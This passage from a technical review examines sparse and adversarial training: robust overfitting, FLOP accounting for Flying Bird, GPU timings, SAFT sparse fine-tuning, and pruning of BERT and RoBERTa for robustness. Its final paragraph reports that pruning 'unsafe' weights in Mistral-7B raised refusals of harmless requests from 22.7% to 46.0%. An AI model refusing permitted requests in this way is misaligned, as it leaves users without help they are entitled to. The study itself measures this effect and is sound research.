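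A more robust teacher did not always produce a more robust student. The strongest teacher, with 73.71%, produced a student with only 44.07%, and robust overfitting returned, with a drop of 5.44 points. The WideResNet-28-10 teacher's student was even worse, with 41.08% and a drop of 7.01 points. Lee and Chung found that these two teachers remained very confident on images perturbed to fool the student, so their soft labels were almost the same as hard labels. To check whether confidence was the cause, they mixed more and more of the true label into the predictions of a teacher that had worked well. The student then overfitted more, and its predictions varied more between training sets.

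Their remedy gives less weight to images whose perturbations fool the student but not the teacher. It consistently improved AutoAttack accuracy over earlier distillation methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. A sparse student might also overfit less when its teacher is overconfident, because it has less capacity to memorise nearly hard labels. Testing this would be more useful than another comparison with plain adversarial training, because the dense student still has a large drop in robust accuracy when its teacher is overconfident.

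## How much computation does sparse adversarial training save?

Training a ResNet-18 with Flying Bird at 80% sparsity takes 69% fewer operations than training the dense network for the same 200 epochs. The saving falls to 41% if only the dense run stops early, and is about 69% if both do. On an ordinary GPU, though, the sparse run probably takes as long as the dense one, because the usual software still multiplies by the zeros.

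### Rebuilding the published count

Chen and colleagues measure cost in FLOPs, the number of floating-point operations, both for classifying one image and for the whole training run. They count a backward pass as two forward passes, so computing a gradient costs three forward passes in all. PGD-10 computes ten gradients to attack each image and an eleventh to update the weights. With 45,000 training images and 200 epochs, the total is

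$$(10+1)\times 3\times 45{,}000\times 200 = 2.97\times 10^{8}$$

forward passes. They put one forward pass of the dense ResNet-18 at $260.07\times10^{9}$ FLOPs, and multiplying the two gives their published training total, $772\times10^{17}$.

The published per-image figure is more than 230 times too high. Adding up the layers of a standard ResNet-18 for 32-by-32 images gives about $0.56\times10^{9}$ multiplications, each followed by an addition, or $1.1\times10^{9}$ FLOPs. At $10^{13}$ operations a second, a plausible rate for one GPU, training would take about nine hours by the corrected total and about three months by the published one.

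The ratios look sound, however. A random mask uses 20% of the dense network's operations at 80% sparsity and 10% at 90%, as it should. The Tiny-ImageNet figure is four times the CIFAR-10 figure, which matches its images having four times as many pixels. The error therefore seems to be a constant factor that cancels when we compare versions of the same network.

The table lists the published training compute on CIFAR-10 in units of $10^{17}$ FLOPs, with the percentage of the dense network's compute in brackets. Training the dense network takes $772.41 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs.

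| Method | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Small dense network | 69.54 (9.0) | 24.31 (3.1) |
| Random mask | 154.40 (20.0) | 77.16 (10.0) |
| One-shot magnitude pruning | 966.63 (125.1) | 877.76 (113.6) |
| Robust Bird | 209.54 (27.1) | 133.42 (17.3) |
| Flying Bird | 239.38 (31.0) | 141.10 (18.3) |
| Flying Bird+ (initial sparsity) | 120.04 (15.5) | 66.67 (8.6) |

One-shot pruning takes more computation than dense training because it has to train the dense network first. The dense run takes the full 772, and training the sparse network at 80% sparsity takes another 194. Chen's group say that Flying Bird+ needs 87.58% fewer training FLOPs than one-shot pruning, but most of that difference comes from the dense run.

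Robust Bird also trains a dense network first, but only briefly and without an attack. Subtracting the adversarial run's FLOPs from the total leaves $17.6\times10^{17}$ for the search, enough for 50 epochs of ordinary training. This is more than the "few epochs" the paper describes, but the search still uses only 2.3% as many FLOPs as the dense adversarial run.

The figure for Flying Bird+ is probably too low. The network starts at 80% sparsity, where it uses about as many FLOPs per image as Flying Bird, and shrinks during training. But its training total is exactly $2.97\times10^{8}$ times the finished network's FLOPs per image, which assumes the network was that small from the start. If its FLOPs per image fell steadily from 80.60 to 40.42 billion, training would take 23% of the FLOPs of the dense run, not 15.5%. If most of the shrinking came late, the share would be closer to Flying Bird's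 31%.

The paper's abstract gives savings of 87.83% in training and 87.82% in inference for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The tables give 86.94% for that network and 87.83% for VGG-16. The difference is small, but both numbers are for Flying Bird+, so they have the same problem.

### Why 80% sparsity leaves 31% of the operations

A convolutional layer applies each of its weights at every position in its output, so a weight costs more in a layer with a larger output. If layer $l$ has $N^l$ weights, sparsity $s^l$ and $P^l$ output positions, the share of operations that remains is

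$$\frac{\sum_l (1-s^l)\,N^l P^l}{\sum_l N^l P^l}$$

In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the first group of layers outputs 32 by 32 positions, and the last group outputs 4 by 4. Each weight in the first group is therefore used in 1,024 multiplications per image, while most weights in the last group are used in only 16. The first group has 1.3% of the network's weights but 27% of its operations. The last group has 75% of the weights and 24% of the operations.

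Flying Bird sets its layer densities with Ideal Gas Quotas, which makes the large late layers the sparsest and keeps the small early ones denser. The resulting network keeps 20% of the weights but 31% of the operations. The random mask in the table has the same density in every layer, so the network using it needs less computation, but it was also less robust.

This suggests a control experiment that the paper lacks. The small dense network in the table has as many weights as the sparse networks keep, but at 80% sparsity it has less than a third of Flying Bird's operations. Narrowing every layer of a dense ResNet-18 to about 56% of its width would give it roughly as many operations as Flying Bird, since the number of operations grows with the square of the width. It would also run faster on any GPU without special software. If such a network were as robust as Flying Bird, sparsity would have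 no advantage in computation.

### When the dense run stops early

The published savings are relative to a dense network trained for all 200 epochs, although that network is most robust shortly after the learning rate falls at epoch 100. Stopping at epoch 105 would cut the dense run's computation by 47.5%. The table shows how this would change the savings, in percent.

| Training run | Cost relative to the full dense run | Saving against the full dense run | Saving against dense, 105 epochs |
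|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 105 epochs | 52.5 | 47.5 | – |
| Flying Bird, 80%, 200 epochs | 31.0 | 69.0 | 41.0 |
| Flying Bird, 90%, 200 epochs | 18.3 | 81.7 | 65.2 |
| Flying Bird+, from 80%, 200 epochs, as published | 15.5 | 84.5 | 70.4 |
| Flying Bird, 80%, 105 epochs | 16.3 | 83.7 | 69.0 |
| Flying Bird, 90%, 105 epochs | 9.6 | 90.4 | 81.7 |

Comparing a full sparse run with a shortened dense one understates the savings from sparsity. Flying Bird at 80% sparsity also loses robustness late in training, so there is little reason to train it for the full run. When both runs are stopped near their peak robustness, the two networks are about equally robust, and the sparse one needs about a third as many operations as the dense one. This comparison is the best case for using Flying Bird to save computation.

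The exact saving depends on when the sparse network peaks, which the published tables don't show. A network that overfits less may peak later. If Flying Bird at 80% sparsity had to train until epoch 150 while the dense network stopped at 105, the saving would be 56%.

Flying Bird+ gains less from stopping early, because near epoch 105 its cost per image could still be close to Flying Bird's.

Early stopping adds a little computation because it requires attacking validation images. Attacking 1,000 images with PGD-10 after every epoch and classifying the results takes 31,000 forward passes, about 2% of the 1.485 million in a training epoch. Checking only the epochs around the learning-rate cut would require even less.

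### Cheaper attacks

Because the attack takes ten of the eleven gradient computations, reducing the number of attack steps can save more than removing weights.

Fast adversarial training, the method of Wong and colleagues, starts from a random perturbation and takes one attack step. Including the gradient for the weights, it takes two gradient computations per weight update, compared with eleven for PGD-10, or 18% of the computation for the same number of epochs. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses one backward pass to compute gradients for both the image and the weights. It updates both at once and repeats each batch several times to let the perturbation build up. Each weight update then takes one gradient computation, or 9% of the PGD-10 computation.

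Both methods save more than Flying Bird does at 80% sparsity, and both run faster on ordinary hardware because they do less computation. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* cites Wong's group as finding that these weaker attacks need not reduce robustness much. The main danger with single-step attacks is catastrophic overfitting.

Chen and colleagues argue that sparsity can be combined with either method. The arithmetic supports them, because a cheaper attack reduces the number of passes and a mask reduces the cost of each pass. Fast adversarial training with Flying Bird at 80% sparsity would cost

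$$\frac{2}{11}\times 0.31 \approx 5.6\%$$

of the full dense PGD-10 run. But sparsity contributes much less to this total. It reduces the cost from 18.2% to 5.6%, a saving of about 13% of the original run, compared with 69% when the attack has ten steps. Chen's group did not train a sparse network this way, so it is also unknown whether sparsity would make catastrophic overfitting more or less likely.

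PGD can take less computation than the published count assumes. An attack step needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights, and computing the weight gradient is about a third of the work. Skipping it would lower the count from 33 forward passes per image to 23. This helps dense and sparse networks equally, but it reduces the relative savings from fast adversarial training, which would then need 22% as much computation as PGD-10.

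### Why scattered zeros rarely save time

GPUs are fast at multiplying dense blocks of numbers stored side by side in memory. When the zero weights are scattered, the program has to store the position of every remaining weight, fetch values from irregular places, and divide work that varies from neuron to neuron. This can easily take longer than multiplying by the zeros.

Ullah, Schultheis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Navigating Extremes* that most studies of dynamic sparse training only simulate sparsity. These studies keep the full weight matrix and apply a binary mask to it, so the GPU does as much computation as it would for the dense network.

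Chen and colleagues probably did the same. The instructions for their released code require PyTorch, its image library and a library of adversarial attacks, but no software for sparse computation. They also report no running times. They say their methods greatly reduce memory use in training, but masks on full-size matrices would not reduce it.

*BARTER* (Sui, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time masks save in ordinary training of two small image-classification transformers, CCT and ViT, on an NVIDIA L40 GPU. The paper's own method, also called BARTER, removes whole attention heads and hidden channels and stores the remaining weights in smaller dense matrices. The table gives seconds per epoch at 90% sparsity.

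| Network and dataset | Dense | SET | RigL | BARTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCT, CIFAR-100 | 68.5 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 11.9 |
| ViT, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.8 | 44.5 | 44.0 | 25.4 |

Masked SET and RigL were slightly slower than dense training, even with 90% of the prunable weights set to zero. They also saved no memory. On CCT, dense training and RigL both peaked at 11.49 GiB, while BARTER peaked at 2.20 GiB. Sui and colleagues therefore count the same number of training FLOPs for masked RigL as for the dense network. By that rule, Flying Bird would save no training FLOPs.

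If Flying Bird behaves like masked RigL, a dense run stopped early at epoch 105 would finish in about half the time of a 200-epoch Flying Bird run, even though Flying Bird has 41% fewer theoretical operations.

Actual reductions in FLOPs don't shorten training time proportionally. BARTER cut FLOPs by a factor of 8.8 on ViT but ran only 1.6 times as fast as dense training. On CCT, it cut FLOPs by a factor of 9.4 and ran 5.8 times as fast. Small matrices can leave much of a GPU idle, and some parts of training take the same time regardless of the number of weights.

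BARTER also traded accuracy for speed. At 90% sparsity, its CIFAR-100 accuracy was 66.13%, compared with 73.49% for the dense network. At 50% sparsity, it reached 72.85% and trained 1.8 times as fast. In adversarial training, removing whole units might work less well than masking individual weights, because it produces a network close to the small dense one that did poorly in experiments by Chen's group.

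### Patterns that hardware can use

Some patterns of zeros make computation easier to speed up. Recent NVIDIA GPUs support 2:4 sparsity, in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This halves the multiplications at best, and it fixes sparsity at 50%. On CIFAR-10, Flying Bird did not reduce robust overfitting in a ResNet-18 even at 60% sparsity, so a 2:4 pattern would probably be too dense to help.

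Another problem is that the backward pass uses the transpose of each weight matrix, with rows and columns exchanged. A matrix with two zeros in every four weights along its rows may not have the same pattern along its columns. *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* explains that the transposed matrix can therefore lose its hardware-friendly structure. Fixed fan-in, the pattern that Ullah and colleagues use, has the same problem. It gives every neuron the same number of incoming connections, which evens out the work and substantially speeds up the forward pass but does not directly speed up the backward pass.

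This is a severe limit for adversarial training because every attack step includes a backward pass. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, cutting the forward pass's time to zero would make training only 1.5 times as fast.

Block sparsity removes whole rectangular blocks of weights. The remaining blocks are dense, so the GPU can process them efficiently in both the forward and backward passes. The coarser pattern lowers accuracy at high sparsity. In the ImageNet experiments of *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks*, a vision transformer at 90% sparsity reached 77.24% accuracy with RigL, which removes individual weights, but 72.89% with DSB, a block-sparse method.

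That paper's own method, DynaDiag, keeps a set of diagonals in each weight matrix. The transpose of a diagonal is also a diagonal, so the backward pass keeps the same kind of sparsity. DynaDiag reached 76.91% at the same sparsity, close to RigL, and trained 1.59 times as fast with custom GPU code. At 60% sparsity, training was slightly slower, at 0.98 times the baseline speed. The abstract gives the baseline for the 1.59 figure as unstructured sparse layers, but the results section gives it as a dense network.

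DynaDiag would be hard to apply to the robust overfitting experiments, which use convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and the Wide ResNet). It scales poorly to such networks because it has to search for separate diagonals in every channel. Chen and colleagues list channel-wise and block-wise sparsity as future work.

### The cost of choosing new connections by gradient

To choose new connections, Flying Bird and RigL occasionally need gradients for weights that the network doesn't have. *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* criticises RigL because this makes the backward pass dense. In principle, only the steps that update the mask need the dense gradient, and it adds very little computation. The full weight gradient takes about as much computation as one dense forward pass, or a little over three sparse ones at 80% sparsity. Flying Bird needs it once every 2,000 iterations,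 during which training takes 66,000 sparse forward passes per image position in the batch, so it adds about 0.005%. For RigL in ordinary training, with an update every 100 steps and no attack, it would add about 1%.

Memory can be a bigger obstacle, although Evci and colleagues point out that the program can compute the dense gradient one layer at a time and discard it afterwards. Ullah and colleagues could not rely on this because they trained text classifiers with up to 2.8 million labels, and the final layer alone would fill much of a GPU's memory. They instead used SET's random growth, which needs no gradients for missing weights. With fixed fan-in, this cut memory use on their largest dataset from 46.3 to 13.5 GiB, while predictive performance fell by about 3%. Memory is not a problem for Flying Bird in a ResNet-18, where the dense gradient for the largest layer takes less than 10 megabytes.

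Gradient growth makes it harder to store a network in smaller dense matrices, because ordinary backpropagation doesn't compute a gradient for a unit once the program has physically removed it. BARTER avoids this problem by copying a useful existing unit to enlarge a layer, so it only needs measurements from the units that remain.

Longer training can also cancel the savings. Ullah and colleagues note that RigL may need up to five times as many steps to match a dense network in ordinary training at 80% sparsity or more. At 31% of the operations per step, a run five times as long would use 55% more operations than dense training. Flying Bird matched the dense network's best robust accuracy without extra epochs, so it seems to avoid this added computation.

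### Timings for adversarial training

The 2025 and 2026 timings for DynaDiag and BARTER come from ordinary training. No one seems to have published comparable timings for sparse adversarial training from scratch in those years. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (2022) has the closest measurement. It reports speedups of 7.0 to 13.7 times over PGD when fine-tuning a language model, mostly from dropping the attack after a short search.

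A useful test would measure how long Flying Bird, a dense ResNet-18 and a narrower dense network each take to reach their best robust accuracy on the same GPU. It should also include fast adversarial training, because that may need the least computation even without sparsity.

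## Does sparsity help when a pretrained model is made robust?

Researchers often fine-tune a model that already does well on ordinary inputs, training it further on attacked inputs, instead of training a robust network from scratch. Sparsity can reduce the memory this takes, and pruning has made some language models harder to fool. But no one seems to have shown that sparsity reduces robust overfitting during fine-tuning, mainly because the relevant papers don't track robustness throughout training.

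"Sparse" can mean two different things here. Pruning removes weights, as in the earlier experiments. Sparse updating keeps every weight but changes only a few:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\big(m \odot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_t)\big)$$

$\eta$ is the learning rate, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on attacked images, and the mask $m$ marks the weights that training may change. The other weights keep their pretrained values instead of going to zero, so the finished network is as large and as slow as a dense one. The argument about limited capacity therefore only partly applies, because the network has fewer adjustable weights for memorising attacked images but keeps what the other weights learned in pretraining.

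### Choosing which weights to update

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, propose a sparse updating method called SAFT. It first runs one epoch of adversarial training for calibration and gives each weight a score, the average size of its gradient on attacked images:

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)|\,\big]$$

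SAFT then selects the top 5% of weights, freezes the rest, and trains for 40 epochs with the same mask. In transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, it selects only from the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers.

The method relies on adversarial gradients being concentrated in a few weights. In ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85 million weights, the top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient on CIFAR-10. The concentration was weaker in a convolutional ResNet-50, at 43.15%. The choice of attack had little effect on which weights were selected, since masks computed with four different attacks shared 83% to 92% of their weights.

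However, the set of important weights changed during training. By epoch 10, a newly computed mask shared only 56% of its weights with the original. Wang and colleagues did not test a version that updates the mask, which would be the closest equivalent to Flying Bird's rewiring.

### Comparison with full fine-tuning

The table compares SAFT with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune with fewer trainable parameters. LoRA freezes each weight matrix and adds the product of two much smaller trainable matrices. ViT-S is a smaller version of ViT-B, and Swin-B is a transformer about as large as ViT-B that applies attention within local windows. Accuracies are in percent.

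| Network and dataset | Clean, full | Clean, SAFT | AutoAttack, full | AutoAttack, SAFT | AutoAttack, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 85.04 | 82.55 | 41.16 | 41.61 | 38.63 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 83.09 | 78.13 | 40.53 | 38.47 | 34.97 |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 72.00 | 67.37 | 35.92 | 33.20 | 29.85 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 64.14 | 62.60 | 22.58 | 21.80 | 19.76 |
| ViT-B, Tiny-ImageNet | 58.82 | 54.40 | 14.92 | 14.34 | 4.89 |

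SAFT was more robust than LoRA in every comparison, with fewer trainable weights. But it beat full fine-tuning under AutoAttack only on ViT-B with CIFAR-10, and its clean accuracy was lower than full fine-tuning's in all five settings. Wang and colleagues describe the remaining robustness gap on ViT-S and Swin-B as about 1%, but under AutoAttack it was 2.06 and 2.72 points, respectively.

SAFT was also less accurate than full fine-tuning under AutoAttack with two other training objectives, by 0.34 points with TRADES and 4.23 points with MART, which gives more weight to misclassified images. With TRADES, though, SAFT's clean accuracy was 0.76 points higher.

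The full fine-tuning baseline is also surprisingly weak. *FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned the same three architectures on CIFAR-10 for the same number of epochs, also after pretraining on ImageNet. The table gives the AutoAttack accuracy (%) of their fully fine-tuned networks.

| Network | SAFT experiments | FullLoRA experiments | 2022 transformer recipe |
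|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 41.16 | 48.26 | 49.06 |
| ViT-S | 40.53 | 46.22 | 46.37 |
| Swin-B | 35.92 | 46.57 | 46.89 |

SAFT's lead of 0.45 points on ViT-B is much smaller than the baseline's shortfall of seven points or more. Yuan and colleagues reached 45.13% on ViT-B even with LoRA, for which they used a much higher learning rate than for full fine-tuning.

The cause of the shortfall is unclear. The other two groups started full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.1, compared with 0.04 in the SAFT experiments. Mo and colleagues also used CutMix and MixUp and limited the size of each gradient. Without that limit, their ViT-B did no better than chance. CutMix and MixUp explain little of the difference, because an otherwise similar ViT-B trained without them still reached 48.33%.

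Full fine-tuning can also do badly for reasons unrelated to overfitting. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) found that training against attacks from the start can keep an ordinary pretrained model from adapting to its new task. Varying the attack strength on a schedule prevented this and improved expected robustness across six pretrained models and five datasets. SAFT may have avoided some of this problem on ViT-B by leaving most of the pretrained weights unchanged.

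### Does it matter which weights are selected?

Wang and colleagues tested whether adversarial gradients are useful for choosing which weights to train. They trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with four masks, each allowing 5% of the weights to change. Accuracies are in percent.

| How the weights were selected | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.32 | 11.92 |
| Largest pretrained weights | 38.32 | 22.18 |
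| Largest gradients on clean images | 54.33 | 25.36 |
| Largest gradients on attacked images | 82.55 | 44.41 |

These differences are far too large to be noise. In Robust Bird, by contrast, masks from ordinary training worked about as well as masks from adversarial training.

But the comparison may exaggerate how special the selected weights are. All four runs used the same learning-rate schedule, and weights with larger gradients move further at a given learning rate. A random 5% of weights would have only about 5% of the total gradient, compared with 67.7% for SAFT's selection, so the random run may have barely adapted. When Yuan and colleagues trained only a small part of a network, they used ten times the learning rate they used to train all of it. A fairer test would tune the learning rate for each mask.

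The clean-gradient mask shared 31% of its weights with SAFT's mask, or about 1.5% of the network. Yet SAFT reached 43.71% accuracy under PGD-20 when it updated only 1% of the network's weights. Either the shared weights left out most of the important ones, or something else limited the clean-gradient run's accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also set the selected weights to zero in the finished SAFT network. Accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 44.41% to 6.23%, whereas zeroing a random 5% of weights lowered it only to 39.86%. But zeroing the selected weights also cut clean accuracy from 82.55% to 30.60%. These weights evidently matter for classification in general, so the experiment is weak evidence that they are specific to robustness.

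### The claim about robust overfitting

Wang and colleagues suggest that sparse updating explains the ViT-B result because it limits the network's effective capacity and so mitigates robust overfitting, but they offer no direct evidence for this. They don't report learning curves, best and last checkpoints, or robust accuracy on the training images, so readers can't calculate either the drop from the best checkpoint to the last or the robust generalization gap. They also don't report using early stopping or weight averaging, or repeating runs with different seeds.

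Without these, the ViT-B result shows only that, in one experiment, changing 3.6% of the weights (the share listed for this network, despite the nominal 5%) gave about the same robustness as changing all of them. The small lead could still be real. Yuan and colleagues ran a low-rank method five times on the same network and dataset and found a standard deviation of only 0.09 points under AutoAttack. If SAFT and full fine-tuning are as stable as that method, chance would rarely produce a lead of 0.45 points. But the lead could come from better-suited training settings or from preserving pretrained features, even if robust overfitting did not decrease.

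Some other results don't fit the capacity explanation well. Swin-B has about as many weights as ViT-B, but SAFT made it less robust than full fine-tuning did. On ViT-B, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 40.82% with 1% of the weights trainable to 41.68% with 7%, so training fewer weights did not help within that range. The first learning-rate cut also came at epoch 35 of 40, which left little time for the kind of decline that Rice and colleagues saw after their first cut. Overfitting could have begun before the cut, but only a learning curve would show it.

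The best evidence in SAFT's favour comes from CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10. Under PGD-20, SAFT had 28.20% accuracy on it, compared with 25.05% for full fine-tuning. LoRA had 27.10%, although it had been two points worse than full fine-tuning on the original test set. Limiting the updates may therefore help robustness carry over to somewhat different images, even when the updates aren't sparse.

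The earlier paper *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) reports that parameter-efficient methods, which train only a small number of weights, still overfitted during adversarial fine-tuning. Adversarially training just the final classification layer first reduced the problem. The study did not test SAFT, but its results are a reason to measure SAFT's overfitting directly rather than infer it from the small number of weights SAFT trains.

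### Time and memory

SAFT saves memory but almost no time. Wang and colleagues measured the cost of fine-tuning ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with an RTX 4090 GPU.

| Method | Seconds per step | Peak memory (GiB) | Estimated hours for 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.118 | 6.55 | 4.86 |
| LoRA | 1.629 | 6.13 | 7.08 |
| SAFT | 1.114 | 5.58 | 4.84 |

SAFT takes as long as full fine-tuning because it still computes every gradient and then discards most of them. If the calibration epoch takes as long as each other epoch, it brings SAFT's total to about 4.96 hours, slightly more than full fine-tuning.

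The memory saving comes partly from the optimizer, which has to store its running averages only for the weights being trained. With $N$ weights, a trainable share $\rho$, and $k$ stored values per weight, this saves at least

$$4kN(1-\rho) \text{ bytes}$$

For ViT-B with the momentum optimizer used here ($k=1$), that is about 0.31 GiB. Not storing the unused gradients could save about another 0.31 GiB. Together these savings account for roughly 0.6 GiB of the measured 0.97 GiB, so the rest must have another source. The calibration epoch may also need more memory than the table lists, because it collects a score for every weight while training the network. A GPU that is too small for full fine-tuning might not be able to run that first epoch.

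The comparison with LoRA depends on the implementation. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the order was reversed, with LoRA taking 8.10 hours and full fine-tuning 11.17.

Using a faster attack saves much more time than SAFT. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that fine-tuning with a single attack step took a quarter of the time of PGD and lowered robust accuracy by 1.39 points on average at $\epsilon = 8/255$. Catastrophic overfitting was much less of a problem than in training from scratch, and training fewer weights made it rarer still. Restricting updates therefore does stabilise training, but against a different failure from robust overfitting.

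### Robust early-bird tickets for language models

*Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* removes parts of BERT, a pretrained language model, instead of freezing them. During a brief adversarial search, the method learns an importance coefficient for each attention head and feed-forward neuron. An $\ell_1$ penalty pushes unneeded coefficients towards zero. The important parts become clear after 0.15 to 0.3 epochs.

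The method then removes a sixth of the heads and 20% to 40% of the neurons, returns the remaining weights to their pretrained values, and fine-tunes for ten epochs without any attack. This is moderate sparsity, and robustness fell sharply when the researchers removed much more.

The baselines included ordinary fine-tuning, PGD, FreeLB (a more efficient form of adversarial training for text), and RobusT. RobusT, from *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2022), uses an adversarial loss to learn a mask over individual weights. The table gives accuracy in percent under TextFooler, which replaces important words with synonyms. IMDB and SST-2 contain film reviews, and AG News contains news articles.

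| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News | Training speed relative to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.8 | 17.9 | 28.6 | 6.8–10.1 |
| PGD | 30.2 | 18.1 | 36.8 | 1.0 |
| FreeLB | 35.0 | 29.4 | 34.8 | 1.2–1.4 |
| RobusT | 58.6 | 28.6 | 35.2 | 0.4 |
| Robust early-bird tickets | 63.8 | 28.8 | 41.0 | 7.0–13.7 |

The pruned model trained only 1.03 to 1.36 times as fast as ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no attacks. The gain in robustness is more impressive, especially on IMDB, but it depends on the attack. Under TextBugger, which also misspells words, PGD reached 56.4% on AG News and the pruned model reached 50.0%. PGD and FreeLB train against small changes to the vectors that represent words, so neither prepares a model specifically for word substitutions.

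The adversarial search was essential. With an ordinary loss in the search, accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB fell from 63.8% to 6.4%, about the same as with random pruning. Robust Bird can use an ordinary search because adversarial training follows it, but here the later training is ordinary, so the robustness has to come from the choice of which parts to keep.

The experiments did not measure robust overfitting. The paper reports one robust accuracy for each finished model and does not compare the best and last checkpoints. It uses "early stopping" to mean ending the search for a mask. Since most of the training involves no attacks, the method may avoid robust overfitting because it uses little adversarial training, in which case the results would be little evidence about the effect of sparsity.

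### Other language and vision-language models

*ROSE* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested sparse updating on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. It chooses a new set of weights to update at every step, using a rule that is almost the reverse of SAFT's. One version runs each input through the model twice, randomly switching off different units each time, and updates the weights that have the least effect on the difference between the two outputs. Another avoids updating weights whose current gradient is far from its recent average.

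Combining the two versions of ROSE gave an average accuracy of 41.1% on four tasks from AdvGLUE, a collection of adversarial text examples. FreeLB reached 37.1% and ordinary fine-tuning 24.8%, with all results averaged over five seeds. Child-Tuning, which updates only the weights estimated to be most informative for the task, reached 22.6%, so updating few weights was not enough to make the model robust. The ROSE experiments don't compare the best and last checkpoints, so they don't show whether ROSE reduces robust overfitting.

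Recent work on vision-language models has mostly limited the updates in ways other than sparsity. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies LoRA to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that adversarial fine-tuning moves CLIP's weights further from their pretrained values than ordinary fine-tuning does, and that this drift makes the model generalize less well. Sparse updates might limit the drift, but "overfitting" here means getting worse on other datasets, which can happen even if robustness on the original dataset doesn't fall late in training.

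The most recent pruning test concerns harmful answers rather than small perturbations. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li et al., 2026) removed about 3% of a model's weights, those most active in unsafe responses relative to safe ones. In the language model Mistral-7B, this cut the rate of unsafe responses from 22.8% to 1.17% but raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 22.7% to 46.0%. In LLaVA, which also takes images, unsafe responses fell from 17.1% to 1.96%, and a score for general usefulness fell from 7.88 to 6.45. The pruned models had no further training, so robust overfitting could not arise.
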